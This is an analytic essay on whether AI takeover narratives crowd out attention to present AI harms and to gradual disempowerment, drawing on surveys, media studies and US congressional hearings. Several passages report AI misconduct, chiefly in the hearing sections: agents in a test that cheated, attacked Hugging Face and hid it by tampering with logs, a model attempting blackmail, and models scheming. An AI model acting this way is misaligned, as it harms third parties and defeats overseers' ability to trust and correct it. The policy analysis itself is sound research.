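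The Mexican attack was misuse directed by a human criminal, whereas the Hugging Face attack resembled science fiction. This suggests that stories affect which incidents get attention. But the victims of the Mexican attack were also outside the United States, and Anthropic never published a dedicated report on it. Digital Spirits suggests that the later incidents got attention partly because the companies themselves stressed their importance. A fair comparison would need incidents in the same country, with similar publicity, that differed mainly in whether a person or an AI system chose the target.

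Research on disease offers one way to study how incidents affect political attention. DeLeo and colleagues counted the entries in the *Congressional Record* that mentioned several diseases in each quarter from 1995 to 2020, and compared them with the number of cases. An increase of about eight human cases of bird flu was associated with roughly a third more entries, while an increase of about 685 SARS cases was associated with only a sixth more. Legislators were probably reacting to what bird flu might become, although the method cannot show that. Actual cases mattered too, since COVID-19 produced the largest increase in entries. Researchers could count mentions of AI risks the same way to check whether attention follows the damage incidents cause or how closely they resemble a takeover.

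The Hugging Face attack also provides a small natural experiment. For five days in July, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked the company but not that the agent was OpenAI's. If coverage and official letters jumped after OpenAI's role became known on 21 July, that would show that the damage alone had not been enough to prompt the increase. It would not prove that takeover stories caused it, because people had also learned that a leading company had failed to control its own models. Drafts of the accord would be more informative. If a draft from before July already contained the alignment clause, the attack can explain when the companies signed but not why the clause was there.

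Experimenters could test the combination directly by randomly dividing people into four groups. One group reads about a real incident, another reads a takeover scenario, a third reads the scenario and then the incident, and the fourth reads neither. Support for a policy, such as compulsory testing of AI models, can then be written as:

Support = *a* + *bE* + *cS* + *dES*

*E* is 1 for people who read about the incident and 0 for the rest, and *S* is defined the same way for the scenario. The baseline is *a*, the effect of the incident alone is *b*, and the effect of the scenario alone is *c*. The last term, *d*, measures how much the scenario changes people's response to the incident.

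Suppose that support is 20% among people exposed to neither the incident nor the scenario, 40% after the incident alone, 22% after the scenario alone and 60% after both. Then *b* is 20 points, *c* is 2 and *d* is 18. The scenario does almost nothing by itself but nearly doubles the effect of the incident, from 20 points to 38. Someone who looked only at the scenario's separate effect would conclude that stories hardly matter, while a survey of its readers before and after the incident would lead people to attribute the whole 38-point rise to the incident. If *d* were close to zero, the incident would have much the same effect whatever people had read beforehand.

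The same experiment could measure support for work on gradual erosion. If the scenario and the incident together reduced that support by more than the incident did alone, the critics would have evidence that takeover stories make incidents draw more support away from work on other risks. Researchers could also replace the incident with a slow-moving statistic, such as labour's falling share of income, and tell only some readers that it had just passed an official milestone. That would show whether a milestone can draw attention to gradual erosion without a disaster.

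## How public, press and research attention responds

A simpler version of that experiment, with stories about AI but no incident, already exists. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online studies with a total of 10,800 participants.

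### Headlines about extinction

In each study, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality.

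In the first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They came to suspect that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they put all three questions to another 4,800 Americans.

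The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read none. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few striking results will turn up by chance. The last column therefore gives P values adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat an effect as real when this value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
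|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
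| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February they also made people more likely to believe that AI could cause immediate harms, the opposite of a distraction effect, but the June result was too weak to confirm this increase.

Only one result favours the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. One would expect a contrast effect here, since a lost job may look small beside the end of humanity. The larger June study did not reproduce the fall. Judging from the published P values, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is still possible. The May and June ranges barely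 overlap. Half the May participants were British, and each person in May rated one statement of each kind, while people in June rated all of them, but nobody knows whether either difference explains the gap.

In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried about present risks". That is true of how likely people thought the harms were, but in the June study they rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally. This result is odd if they took "existential" literally, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the impact question in either direction. Hoes concludes more carefully in the same release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

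These studies provide little evidence about how institutions respond. Participants could give the same high rating to extinction and biased hiring, but a committee with two hours for a hearing has to divide its time between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, which does force a choice, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. Participants also read only five headlines and gave their ratings soon afterwards. If five headlines shift belief in catastrophe by only a quarter of a point, any loss of concern about other harms would probably be even smaller, and years of coverage might have a larger effect.

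The studies also did not include gradual erosion. They counted job losses among the immediate harms, but people can worry about losing their jobs without wondering what their government will do once it no longer needs their taxes. Readers' concern, like donors' money, may shift more easily between takeover and erosion than between takeover and present harms. If so, Hoes and Gilardi tested for displacement where it was less likely to occur.

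*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a survey experiment that shows how a message about erosion could be written. Some participants read only about the benefits of using AI for public tasks such as welfare, taxes and bail, while others also read a paragraph about governments becoming too dependent on AI and losing the ability to do the work themselves. The researchers measured participants' sense of control, trust in government and willingness to hand over such tasks. They did not include a takeover story. Adding one, and showing some participants both messages, would directly test whether fear of a takeover weakens concern about dependence.

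### Which warnings people find compelling

Concern does not always lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which warnings about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

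Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

Unlike a rating, this method forces people to choose, so it models scarce attention better. But it measures only relative appeal. One theme must finish last even if all six would prompt people to call their representatives, and people who choose a message in a survey may never make the call. People may also worry about extinction even though it scored low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people worry about losing control of AI. They also describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs.

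The results also depend on how well the researchers wrote each message. One of the three mental health messages described AI as a good therapist that made the speaker doubt "what's even real anymore", and it performed so poorly that it lowered the average for the theme. Clumsy messages about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in the answer. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, and recommend campaigning on jobs and children because public pressure on those subjects might lead to rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. They had reason to present the winning themes as a workable strategy, but no obvious reason to make extinction look unpersuasive. If campaigners follow their advice, public messages about jobs and children may crowd out those about takeover.

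The advice is only partly encouraging for people worried about gradual erosion. Jobs are the part of the problem most people can easily picture, but people in focus groups seldom connected the threat to their own work with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign about erosion would need people to see lost work as a loss of bargaining power, which is harder to grasp than a lost wage.

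Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, the extinction statement and the UK summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to suicides. This fits the view that incidents drive attention, and makes it harder to believe that extinction had ever much interested the public. It is also what we would expect from the availability research, since people can recall a real death more easily than an imagined takeover.

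### An evening at Harvard

A longer, more personal presentation can change minds more than headlines do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent about 35 answering questions and objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

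About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

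| How much people had heard about the topic before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers moved most. The experts' movement in the other direction amounts to two people, so it could easily be chance.

People who attend a talk about a book with that title are probably worried about AI already, and 93% of the 89 respondents agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence. AI researchers who answered a similar question about probability in 2023 gave a median of 5%, but Kestin and Soares told their respondents to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded", which may have raised the audience's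 estimates. Some respondents may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who was one of the survey's two authors. There was no comparison group at another lecture.

The survey had no questions about bias, fraud or lost work, so it cannot show whether belief in a takeover displaced other concerns. Its main question could also be read to include gradual erosion. Someone who expected people to slowly and permanently lose their influence could give a high answer without expecting a coup, and a talk about superintelligence would still count as having raised concern about both sudden takeover and gradual erosion.

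### What newspapers covered up to 2024

Critics often describe the press as preoccupied with doom. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) checked this against English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported negative impacts of AI and to summarise each impact in one sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries.

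The study gives two figures for existential risk, one for summaries of impacts and one for whole articles. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 1,060 summaries by hand, and 38 of these, or 3.6%, concerned existential risk. GPT-4o then classified the rest, and existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the 16,312 articles. The average article contained about three impacts, so a risk can appear in a larger share of articles than of impacts.

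| | Share of 1,060 hand-coded impacts | Share of 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Economic risks | 13.2% | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 9.4% | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 6.8% | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 3.5% | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 3.6% | 7.2% |

The figure for articles is probably a little high. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on the hand-coded sample, it found 36 of the 38 existential risks but wrongly labelled about a dozen other impacts as existential. The prompt they published also defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently through a copying error. Still, no plausible correction would make extinction a leading subject, since by either measure journalists wrote far more often about jobs and deception.

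Bias had almost the same share of the hand-coded impacts as existential risk, and nearly twice the share of articles. That counts against the strongest complaints about the press, but critics can reply that wrongful arrests deserve much more coverage than an event that has never happened.

Gradual erosion had no separate category. The nearest categories were over-reliance on AI and changes in the structure of power, which together made up 32 of the 1,060 impacts, or 3.0%. Some of the economic stories would also count if they treated lost work as a loss of political influence as well as income. Both erosion and takeover were at most minor subjects in these years.

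A total for almost three years cannot show whether coverage of one risk displaced coverage of another. To find out, researchers would need to check whether stories about bias declined in the weeks when extinction was in the news. A single newspaper can also distort such counts. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles on AI's negative impacts and draws 38% of its United Kingdom articles from the *Guardian*, so a change in that newspaper's coverage could look like a change across the British press. Allaham and colleagues had a similar problem with paywalls, which excluded many newspapers.

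In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) looked for change over time in opinion pieces on AI published in leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three readers divided these among themselves and judged whether each piece stressed a short-term risk (a concrete problem here and now), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential threat) or neither.

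From 2022 onwards, writers of Swedish opinion pieces put more emphasis on short-term risks. That period includes the pause letter, and Sweden was a likely place for extinction to dominate the opinion pages because the Swedish-born physicist Max Tegmark initiated the letter. Bruinsma and colleagues describe much of the media attention after the letter as focused on long-term risk, but their count of opinion pieces does not support that impression. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and 74 articles over more than two decades is a very small sample. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians only 14, so the sample reflects academics' concerns more than politicians'.

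Both counts end before *AI 2027*, the Hugging Face attack and the White House accord, and newer research has not updated them. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, but only from 2018 to 2024. They studied how people make sense of AI, through debates such as whether to speed up or slow down its development, rather than how much coverage each risk received.

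### Coverage in the autumn of 2026

News coverage of the risk of human extinction from AI was easy to find after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published on 9 September, explained how an AI might help build more powerful versions of itself before people understood it, and quoted Sam Altman saying "we are just sailing in unknown waters". It also said that no scientific method could establish the odds. In CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, published on 27 September, experts discussed AI systems that teach themselves to become smarter and whether to take warnings about humanity's survival seriously.

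Critics repeated their complaint at the same time. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, Lennard (2026) argued that executives who present a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while the executives get rich. The article is a small sign that talk of doom can draw attention to present harms, because the doomsaying gave Lennard a reason to raise them. It could also mean that critics now have to argue about extinction before they can discuss anything else.

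A national broadcaster, CBS News, then covered gradual erosion. On 19 October it published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, whose full headline adds that the scenario "may be the hardest to stop". The piece opens with the many new AI assistants from companies such as Meta, Google and OpenAI. In its summary, researchers say the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now, and one calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The page first featured a video about extinction, but by the following evening CBS News had replaced it with one about an "often-neglected" doom scenario.

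The headline is written for readers who know about AI doom but have not heard of this kind, which is fair evidence that the broadcaster's editors thought erosion had received little coverage. It also shows how takeover stories might help erosion get coverage. An editor who has just run a piece on extinction has an audience ready for a variation on it, and "doom scenario" is a better hook than a change in the tax base. But the editors may have been interested for other reasons. The reporter, Shaun Raviv, also held a fellowship from a nonprofit that pays for AI journalism, so the article does not show what the newsroom would have covered with its own money.

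Lennard's complaint about a choice between apocalypse and redemption could apply to this framing too, because a reader who takes erosion for another kind of apocalypse may wait for a single disastrous event, which gradual erosion by definition does not produce. A few articles from one season cannot show a trend, or how many pieces on wages or welfare editors dropped to make room for stories about AI catastrophe.

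### Research on gradual erosion since January 2025

Research on gradual erosion has grown while takeover stories spread. Kulveit and colleagues published a version of their paper in the 2025 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. By August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* could describe gradual scenarios as "a new class" and cite four accounts of them, all dated 2025, alongside a longer list of takeover accounts going back to 2008.

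Later papers have tried to make the idea precise. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who relies on an AI adviser, and measures what that person has lost:

Disempowerment = value attainable without the adviser − value now expected

Both values refer to the goals the person had at the start. Suppose someone could have reached 10 units of what she wanted by herself, but after years of taking advice can expect only 7. Her disempowerment is 3, even if she is now content. The model covers people whose goals stay the same while their power to pursue them shrinks. It leaves for future work the case in which the adviser changes the goals, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from culture. Adding up individuals' disempowerment also doesn't measure humanity's influence, since everyone could get good advice and still lose the power to remove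 a government.

The idea of gradual disempowerment has also spread to neighbouring fields. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies it to armed forces, where people might give up authority through changes too small to notice at the time. It recommends tracking human control over long periods, much as economists forecast from a series of past figures, but says researchers first need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes gradual delegation among its routes to a permanent loss of human agency, alongside more violent ones. The idea has reached courses too. *I started with a workplace question*, a forum post, describes how its writer came across gradual disempowerment on a BlueDot course on AI strategy and began to see workplace findings as possible early signs of it.

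Several of these routes run through the community that worries about takeover. Kulveit and colleagues introduced their scenario by contrasting it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss, so the older story provided both an audience and something to argue against. This is what one would expect if concerns reinforce one another. But AI progress was also drawing people to the subject at the time, and some of them would presumably have thought about dependence on machines without reading takeover stories like Agent-4's.

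Research agendas can also acknowledge gradual erosion but give it little attention. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control to include "passively ceding control" as well as AI systems that undermine control in pursuit of their own goals. But its discussion of risk assessment concentrates on systems' ability to undermine human control and how often they would use it. That work would help researchers anticipate an AI takeover, but not detect whether a ministry had quietly stopped making its own decisions.

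A new topic can also grow without gaining a larger share of research. *Brainrot* (2026) gives the best figures for the wider field, drawn from leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Papers on AI safety, broadly defined to include bias and privacy, rose from about 600 in 2022 (9% of the total) to more than 2,000 in 2025 (about 12%). At a constant 9% share, there would have been about 1,500 in 2025, so safety research grew faster than the conferences as a whole.

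Within that total, the most common topics were information hazards, such as leaks of private data, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious users and harmful content came next, with far fewer papers. Concern about takeover does not seem to have displaced work on present harms in this field. These figures are compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' remark that misuse and abrupt takeover motivate most of the work, because they were describing research on existential risk, which is a much smaller field. The title of *Brainrot* calls deskilling and addiction "overlooked" risks, and deskilling is one way people become dependent on AI. The research closest to gradual erosion may therefore still be small even as the whole field expands.

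Research attention is hard to measure with keyword searches. The phrase "gradual disempowerment" hardly existed before 2024, so a search for it will show rapid growth regardless of how much research on the problem grew. Economists and political scientists were studying automation, inequality and states that depend on oil revenue long before anyone named the combined danger. A search for "loss of control" would find many papers on takeover but miss some of the main ones on erosion because, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out, neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Bales explicitly used that label for their scenarios.

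A fairer count would cover a fixed set of journals and conferences, with readers classifying each paper by the harm it studies, whatever terms it uses. Comparing the years before and after January 2025 would show whether researchers were doing new work or renaming old work.

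## What lawmakers heard about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI", with 15 hours of testimony. Bender and Hanna cite a remark from the first hearing as an example of talk about catastrophe drawing attention away from present harms. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings and found three main ideas about AI that the senators and witnesses shared, none of which was takeover.

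### Benefits, inevitability and national competition

Leach listed the witnesses and the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony into themes. The first theme was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that his company's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, though he added that current systems could not. Senators repeated such hopes with fewer qualifications. Leach argues that these promises made any harm seem worth accepting, and so drew attention away from existing problems such as automated scams against older people.

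The second theme was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and did not expect anyone to pause it. The third theme was national competition, which Leach calls AI nationalism. The head of the AI company DeepMedia warned against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation, and Dally wanted to preserve the American lead.

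If Leach is right, promises of benefit may have drawn more attention away from present harms than warnings of doom did. Claims that AI development was inevitable also worked against people who feared a takeover. Two of the subcommittee's witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause, but Blumenthal ruled out a pause, comparing AI development to a gold rush.

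But the absence of takeover from the three themes is only limited evidence that witnesses rarely raised it. Leach was looking for beliefs that rested on visions of technological progress or on the industry's idea of the public interest, so witnesses could have mentioned extinction often without it becoming a theme. Leach also does not report how often each theme came up. The paper is openly critical of the industry, draws heavily on Bender and Hanna, and describes language models as machines that copy and do not learn. That description has not held up well, although it has little bearing on what senators said in 2023.

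Twenty-one people testified, according to Leach's account and the paper's appendix, but Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen and writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Ten of 21 is slightly less than half. The ten include Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Leach lists under both academia and industry. Marcus told the first hearing that the big companies' preferred plan boiled down to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should. The other eight came from industry alone, and a few other witnesses had once worked for AI companies.

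The subcommittee's choice of subjects does not suggest a preoccupation with takeover either. One hearing was about the future of journalism, another was about election deepfakes, and the other four had general titles, such as "Principles for Regulation".

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Bender and Hanna object to Altman's warning at the first hearing that AI could go "quite wrong". The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes what was said before and after it.

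Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then listed harms people had already seen, including housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud, and said that perhaps the biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Leach's conclusion that the hearings obscured or ignored many existing harms is too strong for this hearing.

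When the questions began, Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs and was optimistic about them. Marcus then pointed out that jobs were probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman replied that his industry might cause significant harm to the world, that this could happen in many ways, and that the technology could go quite wrong. He did not mention extinction, and the next senator, Josh Hawley, asked about elections.

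Blumenthal turned the hearing's plainest reference to extinction into a question about jobs, and Altman's vaguer warning only briefly changed the subject. Of the first twelve senators to question the witnesses, only John Kennedy asked them to suppose that somebody might use AI to kill everyone. Four raised elections, and others asked about songwriters' copyright, local news, languages other than English, predictive policing, children's safety and the power of a few large companies.

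Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and their answers would also have helped with lesser dangers. Christina Montgomery of IBM proposed that companies disclose their training data and how their models perform. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines. Altman suggested a licensing agency and independent audits. He also suggested testing for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", which was the only proposal aimed mainly at preventing takeover.

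The discussion of remedies supports the critics more than the list of topics does. In one exchange, the subject moved from a fake picture already online to a technology that did not yet exist. Senator Mazie Hirono mentioned a widely shared fake picture of Donald Trump being arrested and asked what kind of licensing could protect the country from harmful content. Altman said that companies should label generated images, but that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for when AI came closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Hirono agreed and began to talk about the harms of such systems.

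Montgomery instead wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, with companies testing those uses for bias. A senator who followed Altman's advice would have written a very different law from one who followed hers, even though both had heard about the same harms.

Senator Alex Padilla said he had been going back and forth all morning between this hearing and a Homeland Security Committee hearing on the government's use of AI. Congress can hold two AI hearings at once, so the total time it gives to AI may not be fixed. The extra hours may come from subjects unrelated to AI. Padilla's own time was more limited than that of Congress, since he could not attend both hearings at once.

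The transcript alone cannot show whether takeover stories changed what senators discussed, because it records one morning about two months after the pause letter and there is little to compare it with. Hawley said the subcommittee could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, before the technology had "burst into public consciousness". He attributed the change to the technology itself, and nobody knows how much the warnings about it contributed.

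### Five subjects in four sessions

Takeover was more prominent at the subcommittee's second hearing, in July 2023. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told senators that his research over the past decade had focused on how people could forever keep power over entities that would eventually become more powerful than them. He also estimated that general AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, a figure Leach quotes as an example of exaggerated benefits. The warning and the estimate both depend on AI becoming far more capable than it was then, so a senator persuaded of one would have reason to take the other seriously.

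The table below shows which of five subjects came up at four sessions. A subject counts if a member or witness raised it as a danger or as a reason for policy. "In part" means that somebody described one element of gradual erosion, such as lost work or weakened judgement, without the wider loss of influence. The May 2023 entries are based on the session's transcript. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* covers a House hearing in June 2025, and *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report on the website of Representative Dave Min's office, covers a House roundtable in April 2026. The main sources for the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 are Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) and Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

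| Session | Takeover | Gradual erosion | Misuse | Present harms | Rivalry with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 2023 | Altman proposes testing whether models can copy themselves and escape | In part: Altman worries that users will exercise less judgement | Hawley asks about foreign actors swaying voters | Blumenthal lists housing discrimination and fraud | Coons contrasts Chinese AI with open societies |
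| House, June 2025 | Krishnamoorthi plays a film clip of a "rogue AI army" | In part: Beall warns that people may become unemployable | Clark warns about biological and other weapons | Krishnamoorthi cites a chatbot that encouraged a child to kill his parents | The title includes "Why U.S. AI Must Lead" |
| House, April 2026 | Crane asks if people are "engineering our own destruction" | In part: McGuire fears AI could stop soldiers from using lethal force | Members worry about a model that can hack banks | Timmons asks about pornography that uses a person's likeness | Beall warns of losing the country's competitive edge, though not to China by name |
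| Senate, September 2026 | Hobbhahn describes models that scheme | Kokotajlo says people will rely on AI to explain what is happening | Gaudette describes an attack on a water utility | Moody raises fraud and harm to children | Ernst says China would not pause |

Almost every subject came up in every session, so no single risk entirely displaced the others. One risk could still have taken time away from the rest, but the table does not measure how long each was discussed. Three of the four rows also rely on journalists or commentators, who tend to pick out striking remarks. The press report on the April roundtable put fears of "destruction" in its headline, although the word came from a single question and most of the other worries it describes were more ordinary.

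Mowshowitz's account of the June 2025 hearing is better evidence of how the time was spent, because he was looking for serious discussion of superintelligence and still reports that most of the hearing was about beating China. Members asked about smuggled chips, immigration for researchers, a Chinese start-up and the dangers of building data centres abroad. Peter Wildeford, a commentator he quotes, nevertheless called it the most serious discussion of general AI that Congress had ever held. Both descriptions can be true if earlier hearings had included little serious discussion of the subject.

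Time limits cut short the discussion of takeover itself that day. Representative Jill Tokuda asked about superintelligence after two other questions, and left no time for an answer. Seth Moulton asked Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, what an international agreement on AI should cover. Beall started with missile systems and autonomous weapons, and ran out of time before he could explain what he wanted on superintelligence. Rivalry with China also shaped how some members saw superintelligence. Ritchie Torres described it as a prize that would probably make the first country to reach it the superpower of the century.

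The testimony of Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, does not fit the claim that AI companies used these hearings to spread fear of a takeover. Neal Dunn asked him about a test in which the company's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark emphasised that companies could find such problems through testing, and Dunn replied that he was "not sure I feel a lot better". Clark told another member that safety and speed were not in conflict, since seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars. When Shontel Brown asked about workers, he talked about adapting to AI and spreading its use. Mowshowitz complains that Clark ignored a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could automate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. On this account, Clark played down both takeover and job losses, which are a central part of gradual erosion.

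At the April 2026 roundtable, John McGuire worried that an AI system might prevent American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. His worry is closer to Christiano's scenario of military orders that go unanswered than to the usual fear among critics of automated armies, which is that they would be too obedient. It fits neither category in the table perfectly, because he described neither a seizure of power nor a slow decline in human influence.

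Dave Min came closest to the politics of gradual erosion when he said that people in members' districts would soon feel the effects of AI, and that if Congress did not prepare, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". Min assumed that people would still have enough power to revolt, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that they might not. None of the remarks from 2023 or 2025 in the table connects job losses to people having less influence over government. Lawmakers mostly heard separate parts of the gradual-erosion account, so it is easy to miss when counting hearings, and it was probably easy for the lawmakers to miss too.

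### The rogue AI hearing

The Senate hearing of September 2026 should offer the strongest evidence that takeover dominates Congress's discussions of AI risk. The hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", followed the attack on Hugging Face that July. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists witnesses from METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous behaviour, as well as a law professor and a security executive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also testified. No witness came from a trade union or a civil rights group.

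Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said models already deceived people knowingly while pursuing other goals, and called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Chris Painter, METR's president, began his testimony by stressing that policymakers need reliable facts about what people "have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for a test and that about 700 of them helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat and spent days hiding it, including by interfering with logs. Coordination and concealment on this scale resemble what sudden-takeover accounts describe, although the agents were trying to pass a test.

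Hawley, the chair, was less interested in takeover than the hearing's title suggests. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he was unsure that AI would lead to human extinction but deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. He told the hearing that AI agents were a product, and that a company whose reckless product crashed a hospital's emergency room should pay for the damage. Much the same argument would apply to defective products that don't involve AI.

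Other speakers raised older concerns. Senator Ashley Moody asked about fraud and children, and law professor Paul Ohm called for a comprehensive privacy law. Blumenthal promoted a bill that would have the government evaluate AI for several dangers, including the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets. If takeover stories crowd out other risks, the effect should be strongest at a hearing on rogue AI, yet senators and witnesses still raised several other risks. That fits the view that concerns reinforce one another. But nobody knows whether Moody would have had a hearing on fraud that week if Hawley had chosen another subject.

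Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, spoke mainly about misuse. He described how AI had helped an attacker find a way towards the control systems of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and try thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default login details. He also said that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. More money for those utilities would help against both human attackers and rogue agents, whichever is the greater threat.

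China came up again, and the argument had hardly changed since 2023. Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", and Gary Peters felt caught between the same two dangers. Ruben Gallego, more sceptical, asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. Senators mostly raised China as a reason not to slow down, which conflicts directly with the remedies preferred by people worried about takeover. The argument is less of an obstacle to a rule against biased hiring, which would not require anyone to build weaker AI.

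### Kokotajlo's testimony

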